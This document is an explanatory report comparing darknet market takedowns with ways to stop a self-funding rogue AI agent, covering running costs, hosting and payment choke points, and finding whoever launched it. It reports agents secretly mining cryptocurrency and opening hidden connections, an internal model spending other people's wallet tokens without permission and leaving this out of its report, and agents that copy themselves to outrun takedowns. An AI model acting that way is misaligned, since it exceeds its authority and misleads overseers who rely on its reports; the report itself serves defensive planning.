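# What darknet market takedowns teach about stopping a self-funding rogue AI agent

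## What a darknet market and a self-funding AI agent have in common

A self-funding rogue AI agent is an AI program that no person controls and that pays for its own computing with money it earns or steals. A darknet market is a website for illegal trade, mostly in drugs, that hides its server's location and takes payment in cryptocurrency. Both depend on cryptocurrency and spend some of it on rented computers. Police have been closing darknet markets since 2013, so there is a record of which methods worked against such targets and which did not.

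### How a darknet market works

A darknet market is laid out like an ordinary shopping site. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) compares it with eBay. Vendors post listings, customers order through the site, and the vendors usually ship the goods themselves. Most markets own no stock and instead offer strangers a way to trade when neither side can go to court if the other cheats.

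The central device is escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. The US Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Alexandre Cazes* (2017) describes how this worked on AlphaBay, the market Cazes founded. A buyer sent cryptocurrency to AlphaBay, which credited the buyer's account. When the buyer placed an order, AlphaBay moved the money into an escrow account it controlled. Once the buyer reported that the goods had arrived, AlphaBay released the money to the vendor's account for withdrawal. AlphaBay kept a percentage of each sale as commission, which came to at least tens of millions of dollars. Vendors had to post a refundable bond before listing anything, buyers rated them, and paid moderators settled disputes.

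This means the operator holds everyone's money, and many operators have stolen it. Of the 31 markets that ElBahrawy and colleagues followed between June 2011 and July 2019, 12 ended in an "exit scam", in which the operator shuts the site and keeps the deposits. Police raided nine, administrators closed three voluntarily, and seven were still open. At Sheep Marketplace in 2013, the administrator vanished with $100 million. Users know the risk, so a market depends on their trust as well as its server.

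The server itself sits behind Tor, a network of relays (computers that pass traffic along for other people). Every machine on the internet has an IP address, a number that works much like a telephone number. From an ordinary website's IP address an investigator can usually find the company that hosts it. A site on Tor, called an onion service, never gives that number out. The Tor Project, which develops the software, explains the mechanism in roughly these steps:

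1. The server picks a few relays as "introduction points" and connects to each of them through a chain of other relays, so that even the introduction points do not learn where it is.
2. It publishes a signed list of its introduction points.
3. A visitor reads the list, picks a further relay as a meeting place, and passes word of it to the server through an introduction point.
4. The server connects to the meeting place. Traffic then runs through six relays, three that the visitor chose and three that the server chose, and neither end sees the other's IP address.

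Tor hides a server's IP address, but the server is still in a building and somebody still pays for it. Police eventually seized the servers of all the markets whose histories follow.

### Blockchains, keys and coins

No bank runs bitcoin, the usual currency of darknet markets. Its blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers, lists every transaction. In *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (2017), an appeal by the founder of the market Silk Road, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit called bitcoin "anonymous but traceable". Anyone can see that money went from one place to another, but the ledger does not name the sender or the recipient.

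Cryptocurrency is held at addresses, strings of letters and digits that serve as account numbers. Anyone can create as many as they like, free and without giving a name. Each address has a private key, a secret number that lets its holder spend the money there. Police who find a million dollars in bitcoin can watch it but can't seize it without the key or the help of someone who has it.

A wallet is the software and private keys that someone uses to hold and spend cryptocurrency. ElBahrawy and colleagues compare it to a key chain, which is more accurate than the bank safe comparison that the judges in the Silk Road case accepted. The coins exist only as entries on the ledger, and the wallet holds the keys needed to move them. If two people have copies of the same key, either can move the money, and whoever does so first gets it.

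Most people buy and sell cryptocurrency through an exchange, a company that swaps it for ordinary money or other cryptocurrency. Exchanges often hold their customers' private keys, and many countries legally require them to check who those customers are. The alternative is an "unhosted" wallet, which the *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) defines as one whose user alone controls the keys. The report comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

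The same report covers stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that aim to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. By mid-2025 more than 250 were in circulation, together worth over $300 billion. The dominant kind has a central issuer that holds reserves and redeems the coins. The issuer may also be able to freeze coins in other people's wallets, an ability FATF wants countries to require. The report cites an estimate by the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis that stablecoins made up 84 percent of illicit cryptocurrency volume in 2025.

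Silk Road took only bitcoin, and AlphaBay took bitcoin, Monero and Ethereum. None of these has an issuer that could freeze a balance. An agent working today, by contrast, would probably encounter stablecoins early on. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes a payment standard, x402, that lets websites charge AI agents in stablecoins.

### Silk Road, AlphaBay and Hydra

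Ross Ulbricht created Silk Road in 2011 and ran it under the name Dread Pirate Roberts. By the US government's count, thousands of vendors used it to sell about $183 million worth of illegal drugs. It closed in October 2013.

AlphaBay opened in December 2014 and closed in July 2017. US prosecutors charged Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian living in Thailand, as its creator and administrator, but he died in custody before trial. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported that the site had over 350,000 listings near the end, compared with about 14,000 on Silk Road when it closed (*AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down*, 2017). The number of users is less certain. Afilipoaie and Shortis (*Crypto-market enforcement*, 2018) attribute an estimate of 200,000 customers and 40,000 vendors to the FBI, but the DEA traces both figures to a claim by one AlphaBay staff member. Afilipoaie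 and Shortis also report more than $1 billion in total transactions.

Hydra served mainly Russian-speaking countries from 2015 until April 2022. It received about $5.2 billion in cryptocurrency, and in 2021 it handled an estimated 80 percent of all darknet market transactions, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Investigation Leads to Shutdown of Largest Online Darknet Marketplace*. (The dollar totals for the three markets are only roughly comparable, because one measures drug sales, one all transactions and one money received.) The United States charged Dmitry Pavlov, a resident of Russia, with administering Hydra's servers. In December 2024 a Russian court sentenced Stanislav Moiseyev to life in prison, and state news agencies, citing anonymous officials, named him as Hydra's founder. The Moscow prosecutor did not publicly link the verdict to Hydra, according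 to The Record's *Russia delivers historic life sentence to suspected founder of darknet marketplace* (2024).

### What counts as a self-funding rogue agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening web pages, running code or making a payment. After each action, it looks at the result and decides what to do next. Most agents work for somebody who pays the bills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest published definition of an agent that has no such backer. Their "self-sovereign agent" works without a human watching, obtains and spends its own resources, can move or copy itself to other machines, and changes its behaviour when conditions change.

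Qu and colleagues describe four levels of increasing independence. At level 1, a sponsor supplies the agent's accounts and computing and can shut it down by stopping the process. At level 2, the agent holds its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs, but it still runs in one place, so shutting that place down disables it however much money it has. At level 3, it can start copies of itself on new machines. At level 4, it can also rewrite its own strategies and code. As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no agent that had reached level 4, though developers had built partial versions.

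Their category is wider than that of rogue agents in one way. Their agents keep the goals a developer gave them, and some share a wallet with that developer or pay the developer part of the surplus. A developer who can empty the wallet has a good deal of control over the agent, and an agent is rogue only if nobody has that control. But a rogue agent doesn't have to copy itself, so a single level 2 agent that has escaped its owner's control already qualifies, and it is a much easier target than a level 3 agent.

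An agent that earns money and rents servers falls outside the definition if a fraudster holds the keys and gives the orders. Police can treat such an agent as a tool of the crime. But it can become rogue during a case if the fraudster dies or loses interest and the agent keeps paying its bills. Investigators looking at the payments might see no difference.

Unlike a darknet market or a self-funding agent, malware on stolen machines has no hosting bill, because it runs on computers whose owners do not know it is there. Freezing its money would therefore leave it running. Qu and colleagues add that traditional malware is typically static and built for one purpose, whereas an agent can refine its tactics based on what works.

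An agent can also misbehave inside its developer's own systems, for instance by working around a restriction during a test. The developer owns those machines and can switch them off, however serious the misbehaviour. The agent becomes a self-funding rogue agent only if it gets out of those systems and finds a way to pay for other machines.

How an agent can be stopped also depends on where its model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines. The agent's own program, which is fairly small, runs on a rented server and sends each question to the provider over the internet, and the provider can end this by closing the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files, including the "weights" (the numbers that training produced), and run the model without the maker's permission, so an agent built on one has no model account to close. But it has to rent machines powerful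 enough to run the model, which cost more than a small server, and the companies that rent them out can still withdraw them.

### The comparison

| | Darknet market | Self-funding rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Commission on each sale | Paid work, trading, fraud or theft |
| Spendable money | Cryptocurrency in wallets the operator controls | Cryptocurrency in wallets whose keys the agent holds |
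| Servers | Rented machines behind Tor | Rented machines, plus a hosted or open-weight model |
| Counterparties | Vendors, buyers, hosting companies, exchanges | Customers or victims, hosting companies, model providers, perhaps exchanges |
| Person in charge | An operator whom police can jail | Nobody |
| Trust | Users must trust the market with their deposits | Suppliers mostly need to see the payment arrive |
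| Copying | A copy of the site still has to win back its users | A copy can start work once it has a server and money |

The first four rows give the reasons to learn from the markets. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent has no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account, which pushes it towards using cryptocurrency and buying computing power from companies that accept it.

A darknet market and a self-funding agent are less alike in their need to cash out. According to the indictment, AlphaBay's operators sent their earnings to exchangers, converted them into ordinary money and spent it on themselves. An agent would need computing power, and some sellers of it take cryptocurrency directly, so the agent may never have to cash out. Investigators would then lose the place where a company is most likely to have checked somebody's identity.

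The other large difference is that an agent can copy itself. Qu and colleagues give the condition for survival as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that a family of copies survives if new ones start up faster than defenders can shut them down. This condition applies when defenders remove copies one at a time. Shutting down every copy at once would end the family whatever the earlier rates had been. Each new copy also costs money, so a family with empty wallets dies out even if nobody touches its servers.

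None of this makes a self-funding agent inherently unstoppable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that combines crypto and AI, lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the possible dangers. But it also treats the idea that a wallet is enough to make an agent autonomous as a misconception, since the people who administer the agent's servers can shut them down.

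The comparison is an argument by analogy. If cutting off a resource hurt the markets, and an agent needs the same resource, then cutting it off should hurt the agent too. Each takedown method needs to be tested separately, because closures often combined several. When US authorities closed Silk Road, they arrested the operator and seized the servers in the same month, and only seizing the servers has an obvious counterpart for software that nobody runs.

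## What the agent must earn and what it depends on

The first task in an operation against a self-funding agent is to find out what it costs to run, whether its income covers that cost, and who its suppliers are. Police could mostly skip this step with darknet markets. AlphaBay earned far more in commissions than its servers could have cost, so it wasn't going to run out of money. An agent may be much closer to going broke. If it loses money every day, investigators can consider waiting for its money to run out, but if it earns more than it spends, someone has to take away its money, customers or machines.

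### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when the revenue it can expect over some period, such as a day or a week, at least matches its operating costs over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the expected revenue. The costs are:

- C_inf: inference, the computing a model does each time it produces an answer
- C_tool: outside tools and paid online services
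- C_cloud: rented servers and storage
- C_tx: fees for cryptocurrency transactions
- C_retry: money wasted on failed attempts and repeats

(An agent that runs its own model on rented machines pays for inference through its server bill, so anyone doing the sum should count that bill only once.)

The left-hand side is an average, and an agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money in a bad week unless it keeps a reserve. Conversely, an agent that steals a large sum once can then keep running at a loss for months. Investigators therefore need both the agent's spendable balance and its daily profit or loss to estimate its runway, which is how long its money will last. Qu and colleagues add that an agent doesn't have to earn all the time or be good at many things. One narrow line of work that pays now and then may be enough, so a loss-making week is weak evidence that an agent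 is finished.

Running out of money may not stop an agent permanently. Hu and Fangting (2026) argue in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that an agent living on a blockchain can only go bankrupt, not die, and that anyone could revive it decades later by topping up its wallet. Their argument is most convincing for an agent whose code and memory are actually stored on the blockchain. An agent on an ordinary rented server is more fragile, because the hosting company will eventually wipe a machine that nobody pays for. The agent could then come back only if its files survived somewhere else.

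### Which lever stops an agent at each level

A lever is a kind of action that authorities or companies can take against a target, such as an arrest, a freeze on funds or a server seizure. Which lever will work depends largely on how independent the agent is, which Qu and colleagues rank in four levels.

Strictly speaking, a level 1 agent is not self-funding, because a sponsor still pays its bills. The way to stop it is to pressure the sponsor to stop the process or cancel the agent's login credentials. This is the agent case most like Silk Road, where police had a person to find.

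A level 2 agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host or one account tied to an identity, which Qu and colleagues call its choke point. A choke point is a service that a target needs and that a few identifiable parties can withhold. Closing that host or account is the quickest way to stop the agent. Freezing its funds works more slowly, since the agent may have paid its host in advance. But shutting down the server leaves the money in the wallet, and anybody with a copy of the agent's files and private key could start it again.

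Level 3 is where closing one server stops being enough, because the agent can rent another and copy its keys and memory across. The useful levers are the ones that reach every copy, and much depends on how the copies hold their money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- All copies share one wallet with the developer. Whoever can freeze or empty that wallet cuts off the whole family.
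- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps what it earns. Investigators have to find every wallet.
- Each copy has its own wallet but passes part of its surplus to one it shares with the developer. Freezing the shared wallet leaves the copies running, but the payments into it connect them to each other and to a person.

Qu and colleagues expect agents that pay their developers to appear before fully independent ones, since developers have a reason to build them. That would help investigators. The agent is also vulnerable if every copy calls the same hosted model, because the provider can cut them all off at once. If investigators instead remove servers one at a time, they have to work faster than the agent can copy itself.

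A level 4 agent can also rewrite its own code and change how it earns. A measure that worked last month may fail after the agent moves to another host or another kind of income. No single measure reliably stops such an agent, so an operation would have to combine several to leave it with neither money nor a place to run. Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments "affects prevalence, not existence", since an agent can spread across providers and countries. This is a fair point about whether such agents will exist somewhere, but it doesn't show that a particular agent would survive if every company it uses refused to serve it. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that self-modification is currently unreliable and can break things that used to work.

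It isn't obvious from outside whether an agent seen on one server is a level 2 agent or the only visible copy of a level 3 family. Closing the server helps much less if there are other copies, so it is worth looking for payments to other hosting companies before touching it.

### A worked budget

Suppose an agent runs a large open-weight model on eight rented GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, at $2.50 an hour each:

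8 × $2.50 × 24 hours = $480 a day, or $14,400 for 30 days

The $2.50 is an assumption. Prices vary with the chip and the seller, and each dollar added to the hourly price adds $192 a day to the bill. At $2.50 an hour, an agent with $14,400 and no income would be able to pay for 30 days.

An agent can instead pay to use a model that a provider hosts. Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. The AI company Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens sent to its Claude Fable 5.2 model and $40 per million tokens the model writes, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A call that sends 20,000 tokens and gets 2,000 back costs 16 cents plus 8 cents, or 24 cents. At that price, the same $480 a day buys 2,000 calls, or one about every 43 seconds.

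| How the agent runs | Assumption | Per day | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on eight GPUs | $2.50 an hour per GPU | $480 | $14,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, busy | 2,000 calls a day | $480 | $14,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, slow | 125 calls a day | $30 | $900 |
| Low-cost model | $1 an hour | $24 | $720 |

The last row uses a figure that Qu and colleagues quote from MiniMax, the developer of the M2.5 model. The figure applies only under certain configurations. None of the rows includes tools, transaction fees or failed attempts, and the hosted rows also leave out the small server that runs the agent's own program.

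The GPU bill is the same whether the agent is busy or idle, though several copies of the agent can share the GPUs, which lowers the cost per copy. With a hosted model, the agent can make fewer calls when money is short and stretch a small balance over weeks. A hosted model is also cheaper below about 2,000 calls a day, on these assumptions. But it leaves the agent dependent on a company that can close its account, so an agent without much money may be easier to stop than one that can afford its own GPUs.

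### Whether agents can do work that people pay for

Qu and colleagues doubted in April 2026 that agents could earn enough, partly because the best agent on a test of freelance work had succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time. That figure is now badly out of date. It comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on real freelance projects from start to finish. An agent succeeds if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

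By mid-2026 the best rate had reached 15.8 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 41.3 percent, almost twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8 percent). These November figures come from Anthropic's own comparison, cited in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

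These rates allow a rough estimate of income. The index has 240 projects worth more than $140,000 in all, as Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page records, which makes about $583 each. If clients paid only for acceptable work, an agent could expect this much for each project it tried:

- at 2.5 percent, about $15
- at 15.8 percent, about $92
- at 41.3 percent, about $241

The Center for AI Safety let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, a limit chosen so that most projects would cost less. An agent that spent close to the limit would have lost money in mid-2026, but at the November rate it would have about $91 left over. Two projects a day would then bring in roughly $480, the price of the eight GPUs. But the 41.3 percent is a hosted model's result. An agent paying for GPUs would be running an open-weight model, and those are some months behind the best hosted ones.

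The estimate is probably generous in other ways. The projects that agents complete may be the cheaper ones. The testers also gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Some failures would also harm an agent more than losing the fee. On one architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 handed in a good-looking picture from an image generator instead of a render of its malformed 3D model. A client who opened the model file would see the problem straight away and might report the account.

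Models do less well in tests on a research organisation's everyday work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent on the scoring guide, and a client may well pay nothing for a job that is only two-thirds done. A month later, Hong (2026) reported that Epoch had tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that none met the standard it sets for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

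Still, lack of skill no longer rules out a self-funding agent. But in all of these tests, somebody gives the agent its work. Outside a test, it has to find a client, win the job, keep its account open and collect the money.

### What agents have earned so far

One agent's finances suggest how hard that is. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, an AI agent blogging as samiopenlife lists a budget of $30 a day and a single paid contract, for building a bot, in its second week. Two publishing sites shut its accounts without giving a reason. One job market for agents rejected all its bids, and another produced no work. The $50 covered less than two days of its costs. Somebody else paid the rest, and the post doesn't identify that person or whoever launched the agent. This makes it a level 1 agent, far from self-funding. It is also a single self-reported case, and readers can't be sure how much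 of the post a person wrote. But the agent mostly had trouble getting accounts and customers, which the freelance tests do not measure.

Some agents have done better. Qu and colleagues cite a developer named Benavides, whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would just cover the running costs of an agent that needs a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. Nobody has shown that the income would last, and the agent was not rogue, since Benavides built and launched it.

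Selling tokens looks more lucrative. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, became a "crypto millionaire", according to a BBC headline that Qu and colleagues cite. They class it as a partial case that a developer built to make money. Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, comes closer to a self-funding agent. Its agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to cover their running costs and produce successor agents. Hu and Fangting report that some survived in the market and others did not. The survivors presumably covered their costs for a while, though neither paper gives financial accounts. Qu and colleagues consider such agents fragile because most have one source of income, usually "meme coins" (tokens whose value rests on little more than popularity), and because a platform can change its rules.

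A project called Conway publishes an open-source agent template, the Automaton, that wakes at set intervals to check its tasks and wallet balance. The agent cuts its spending when the balance runs low and stops when it reaches zero. Conway also sells servers and model access for stablecoins without asking customers to register or prove who they are. Whether it does so at any meaningful scale was unverified when Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* covered it, and the article gives no earnings for any Automaton. Anyone can download the template and launch an agent, so investigators would need to look for whoever started that particular copy. They could switch the agent off by emptying its wallet, but taking only part of the money would be much less effective because the agent would respond by spending less.

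Other agents have tried to take money or computing without earning it. An Alibaba-affiliated research team was training an agent called ROME when security alarms revealed that it was trying to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing computing work for a blockchain network in exchange for coins. It had also opened a hidden connection from inside the team's system to an outside computer. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that nobody had prompted it to do either, and mentions no earnings. ROME ran on the team's own machines, so the team could tighten its restrictions, and ROME never had to cover its own costs.

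An OpenAI model spent somebody else's cryptocurrency tokens to finish a job. On 26 June 2026 the model, an internal research model, was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to run it on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that after failing to get free tokens, the model wrote a script to check 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, the sets of words that unlock wallets. It found a wallet with enough tokens and used them to pay the fees. In its logged reasoning it raised the question of permission, then treated the spending as acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. Its final report left the spending out. OpenAI had launched the model and paid for its computing, so this was not a self-funding agent either,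 and the tokens were nearly worthless. The case matters more because it went unnoticed for three months, until OpenAI found it on 25 September in an audit of its own records.

Unnamed attackers built and operated the agent that Symantec's security researchers described in October 2026, and it had criminal aims from the start. The researchers captured its full instructions that summer with a honeypot, a fake AI service left open on the internet to attract attackers. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, explains that the agent looks for other people's exposed AI models and uses them without paying. It could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including stealing passwords and installing mining software on victims' machines. The honeypot did not run the agent's tools, so there is no evidence that the agent earned anything.

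Stolen computing pushes C_inf and C_cloud in the break-even condition towards zero, so almost any income is enough. Like other malware on stolen machines, an agent running this way falls outside the definition of a self-funding agent, and the people who can stop it are the owners of the machines and models it uses. Human criminals are already combining agents with self-spreading software. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) built around an AI agent, which spreads from one machine to others it can reach and takes orders from its operators through the messaging app Telegram.

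As of December 2026 there appears to be no public record of an agent that has supported itself outside human control. In August, Hu and Fangting still treated the spread of ownerless agents as a speculative future possibility. Agents have sold tokens, earned small fees, spent from a wallet without permission and started successors, but no documented case combines these in an agent that nobody controls. The lack of a record is only moderately reassuring, because OpenAI took three months to notice unauthorised spending by a model even though it held complete logs, and a rogue agent would have no owner to audit it.

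### What the agent depends on and who could withhold it

The wallet is the only item on the list that nobody can refuse to supply, and Qu and colleagues point out that the underlying system has no way to disable one. Authorities have to act on the coins inside it or on the businesses that accept them. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that cryptocurrency is not yet widely used for payment, so those businesses are still fairly few.

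Intermediaries can make the agent harder to identify or refuse. Some companies resell access to many AI models and take cryptocurrency. The model's developer may then see only the reseller's account, so investigators need the reseller's records to pick out the agent. Swaps are blockchain programs that automatically exchange one coin for another, and they have no staff who could refuse a customer. But Hu and Fangting point to parties around these programs that can refuse: the websites through which people reach them, the issuers of the stablecoins they handle, and the "oracles" that feed them outside data such as prices.

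| Dependency | Who could withhold it | Where investigators lose their grip |
|---|---|---|
| Income source | Freelance, publishing and token-selling platforms; clients; victims who secure their systems | Income from theft needs no platform's consent |
| Wallet | Nobody, but a stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze the coins, and anyone with the private key can move them | Coins such as bitcoin have no issuer |
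| Exchange or swap | The exchange; for a swap, the website, stablecoin issuer or oracle | An agent whose suppliers accept the coins it earns needs neither |
| Host | The company renting out the machine and the data centre behind it | Some sellers keep no customer identities, and decentralised computing markets may have no central company to ask |
| Model | For a hosted model, the provider or reseller | Nobody can recall an open-weight model's files, which leaves only the host |
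| Domain names | The registrar that sold the name and the registry that runs its ending, such as .com | An agent that only uses other people's websites needs no name of its own |

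## Finding the person behind it

Police investigating Silk Road and AlphaBay needed above all to identify who ran each site, because that person controlled the servers, the passwords and much of the money. A self-funding agent has no operator, but some person or company launched it and may still hold copies of its keys or be starting new copies of the agent. They are therefore worth searching for, although the search may yield much less than it did with the markets.

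### How investigators identified Ross Ulbricht

US agents began investigating Silk Road in 2011, after drug parcels turned up at Chicago's O'Hare airport. They knew the man in charge only by his username, Dread Pirate Roberts. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit recounts that investigators in Maryland looked into two other men, Anand Athavale and Mark Karpeles, before dropping both.

Gary Alford, an agent of the US tax authority, found the right name on the ordinary web. In May 2013 he came across a chat-room post from early 2011, just before Silk Road opened, in which a user called "altoid" asked whether anyone had seen the site yet and compared it to an anonymous Amazon. The early date suggested inside knowledge, so Alford read everything else altoid had written. One message asked for programming help and gave a Gmail address made up of Ross Ulbricht's full name. Altoid had apparently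 deleted the message, but another user's reply still contained it, according to a New York Times account quoted in emptywheel's *The Heroic IRS Agent Story Should Raise More Questions about Silk Road*.

At the trial Alford pointed to a job advertisement that altoid had posted on a bitcoin forum in October 2011, again with the Gmail address. Courthouse News reported that this post let Alford get a search warrant for the emails Google held. Ulbricht had made a similar mistake on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. He asked under his own name how to connect to a hidden Tor site, then changed the account name to "Frosty". The Register (2013) reports that the FBI recovered the original name with a subpoena.

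These posts made Ulbricht a suspect, but they didn't prove that he was Dread Pirate Roberts. In September 2013 the government obtained five court orders to record which IP addresses his home router and devices connected to, but not the contents of the traffic. This helped investigators match the times he was online with the times Dread Pirate Roberts was. Jared Der-Yeghiayan of the Department of Homeland Security had also been working undercover on Silk Road's support staff since July as "Cirrus", a username he bought from its previous owner, according to KQED (2025), a San Francisco broadcaster.

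On 1 October 2013, agents watched Ulbricht walk into a public library in San Francisco. A few minutes later, Dread Pirate Roberts appeared in the staff chat. Der-Yeghiayan, writing as Cirrus, asked him to look at some flagged messages, which required him to log in to the market as its administrator. Once he did, other agents pulled the laptop out of his reach and handcuffed him. The chat with Cirrus was open on the laptop, along with a page called "Mastermind" that only Dread Pirate Roberts could use.

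The staging mattered because the laptop was encrypted. If Ulbricht had closed it, it would have become "a brick", in the words of an FBI computer scientist quoted in Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup*. Because it was open, investigators got his journal, thousands of pages of staff chats, a copy of the site's database, a list of its servers and about $18 million in bitcoin. Silk Road went offline the next morning.

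### How investigators identified Alexandre Cazes

When AlphaBay opened in December 2014, it sent new users a welcome email with Cazes's personal Hotmail address in the header. Investigators learned of this only in December 2016, according to the complaint quoted by The Daily Beast. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the same address appeared on a website where Cazes had left a comment in French. He had also reused other identifiers on AlphaBay and elsewhere, including the username Alpha02 and a company name.

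A US court issued a warrant on 1 June 2017, and Thai police arrested Cazes at his home in Bangkok on 5 July. This time the police gave him a reason to log in by knocking AlphaBay offline. They crashed a car into his front gate to draw him outside before he could lock or wipe anything. In the bedroom they found his laptop open and unencrypted. He had logged in to the site's server as "Admin" and was trying to restart it, according to the forfeiture complaint quoted by Lawfare. The laptop also held text files with passwords for AlphaBay and its hosting services, as CoinDesk's *US Government Seizes Lambo and Crypto Millions from Dead Dark Web Kingpin* describes.

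Cazes died in custody on 12 July, apparently by suicide, according to a case summary by UNODC, the United Nations drugs and crime office. Investigators could no longer prosecute or question him, but they already had his passwords.

### What gave the operators away

Although Tor hid both markets' servers, the founders had written things elsewhere under names that led back to them. Both men made this mistake when their sites were new, and it went unnoticed for about two years. What Ulbricht wrote survived only because a stranger had quoted it. An investigator looking for an agent's origins should therefore start with its earliest traces and immediately ask companies to preserve their records, since many will eventually delete them.

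Two solved cases can't show how often this works, because an operator who made no such mistake might never appear in a court paper. Takedowns also don't always start with an arrest. Hydra lost its servers in April 2022, more than two years before a Russian court sentenced its suspected founder.

The arrests were so productive because one man had most of the control. According to the AlphaBay indictment, Cazes had the final say over staff, user accounts and earnings. But the US Department of Justice also describes a "security administrator" with high-level access to the site, so arresting Cazes alone did not remove everyone who could run it.

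Undercover work also gave two federal agents on the Silk Road case, Shaun Bridges and Carl Force, the chance to steal from the people they were investigating. Bridges used a captured staff account to reset users' passwords and take $350,000 in bitcoin, according to the criminal complaint. Force sold Dread Pirate Roberts supposed inside information about the investigation. Both went to prison, and Ulbricht argued on appeal that their conduct had made his trial unfair. The appeal failed, but prosecutors apparently had to leave out some evidence because Force might have touched it. Investigators who copy an AI agent's private key would face the same temptation to steal, so a second person should keep a record of who has access.

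An agent has no staff whose accounts police could take over, but it has to deal with strangers, so an investigator can pose as a client or a supplier. The Symantec researchers captured an agent's instructions this way by running a fake AI service. Such instructions might contain a name, a server address or some other lead to whoever wrote them.

### Telling an AI from a criminal using one

Before looking for whoever launched an agent, investigators have to work out whether they are dealing with one. Round-the-clock activity and instant replies are evidence of automation, but a fraudster's software produces the same signs. Dread Pirate Roberts signed his messages with one unchanging private key, which was good evidence of a single author because police found the key on Ulbricht's laptop. But an unchanging key doesn't show whether a person or a program is signing, since either can use one.

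How the money is spent may help show whether a person is behind the agent. AlphaBay's operators spent their earnings on themselves, and Cazes owned a Lamborghini. If an agent's income goes only to computing companies for months, somebody is less likely to be living off it, though a patient criminal could still be letting the balance grow.

Better evidence would come from records kept by the agent's server or the company that hosts its model. These may show whether a person has been sending the agent instructions and when the last one arrived. Even then, investigators can't easily prove that nobody is in control, because a person may hold the keys without using them. Hu and Fangting point out that nothing on a blockchain changes when an agent's owner dies, so the wallet keeps paying as before.

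People who launch agents will also have a reason to claim they lost control. Ulbricht's defence was similar. He admitted creating Silk Road but argued that he had sold it in 2011 and that the real Dread Pirate Roberts had planted files on his laptop. The laptop had crashed while the FBI was copying it, and an FBI agent conceded it was hard to tell whether it had contained malware. Prosecutors responded with Ulbricht's emails and Facebook photos, which matched trips Dread Pirate Roberts had mentioned in chats. In one chat from December 2011, Ulbricht wrote that two people believed he had sold the site and were "quite convinced of it". The jury convicted him in about three and a half hours. In an agent case, the equivalent evidence would be a command the deployer sent or a withdrawal they made after supposedly losing control.

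The opposite mistake is to find a person and assume they are in charge. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that hires people through online labour platforms to pass identity checks for it, without telling them what the checks are for. Their work is speculative design and reports no actual case, but the name on an account could belong to someone who did an hour's paid work and knows nothing else.

### The RAND exercise

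*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which officials and analysts had to respond to an attack without knowing who was behind it. RAND, an American research organisation, ran the exercise, called "Robot Insurgency", four times from spring 2025, with different people each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the president's senior national security advisers in a two-hour meeting.

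In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody told the players who had done it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world, with no known motive.

All four groups debated who was responsible, and their preferred responses depended on the answer. If it was China, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would quickly need China's help to lock down networks. A government could hardly prepare to confront China while working closely with it, so the players wanted a way to attribute AI-enabled attacks quickly. They noted that private companies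 have much of the necessary expertise, and that the government would have to get information from the owners of the affected networks.

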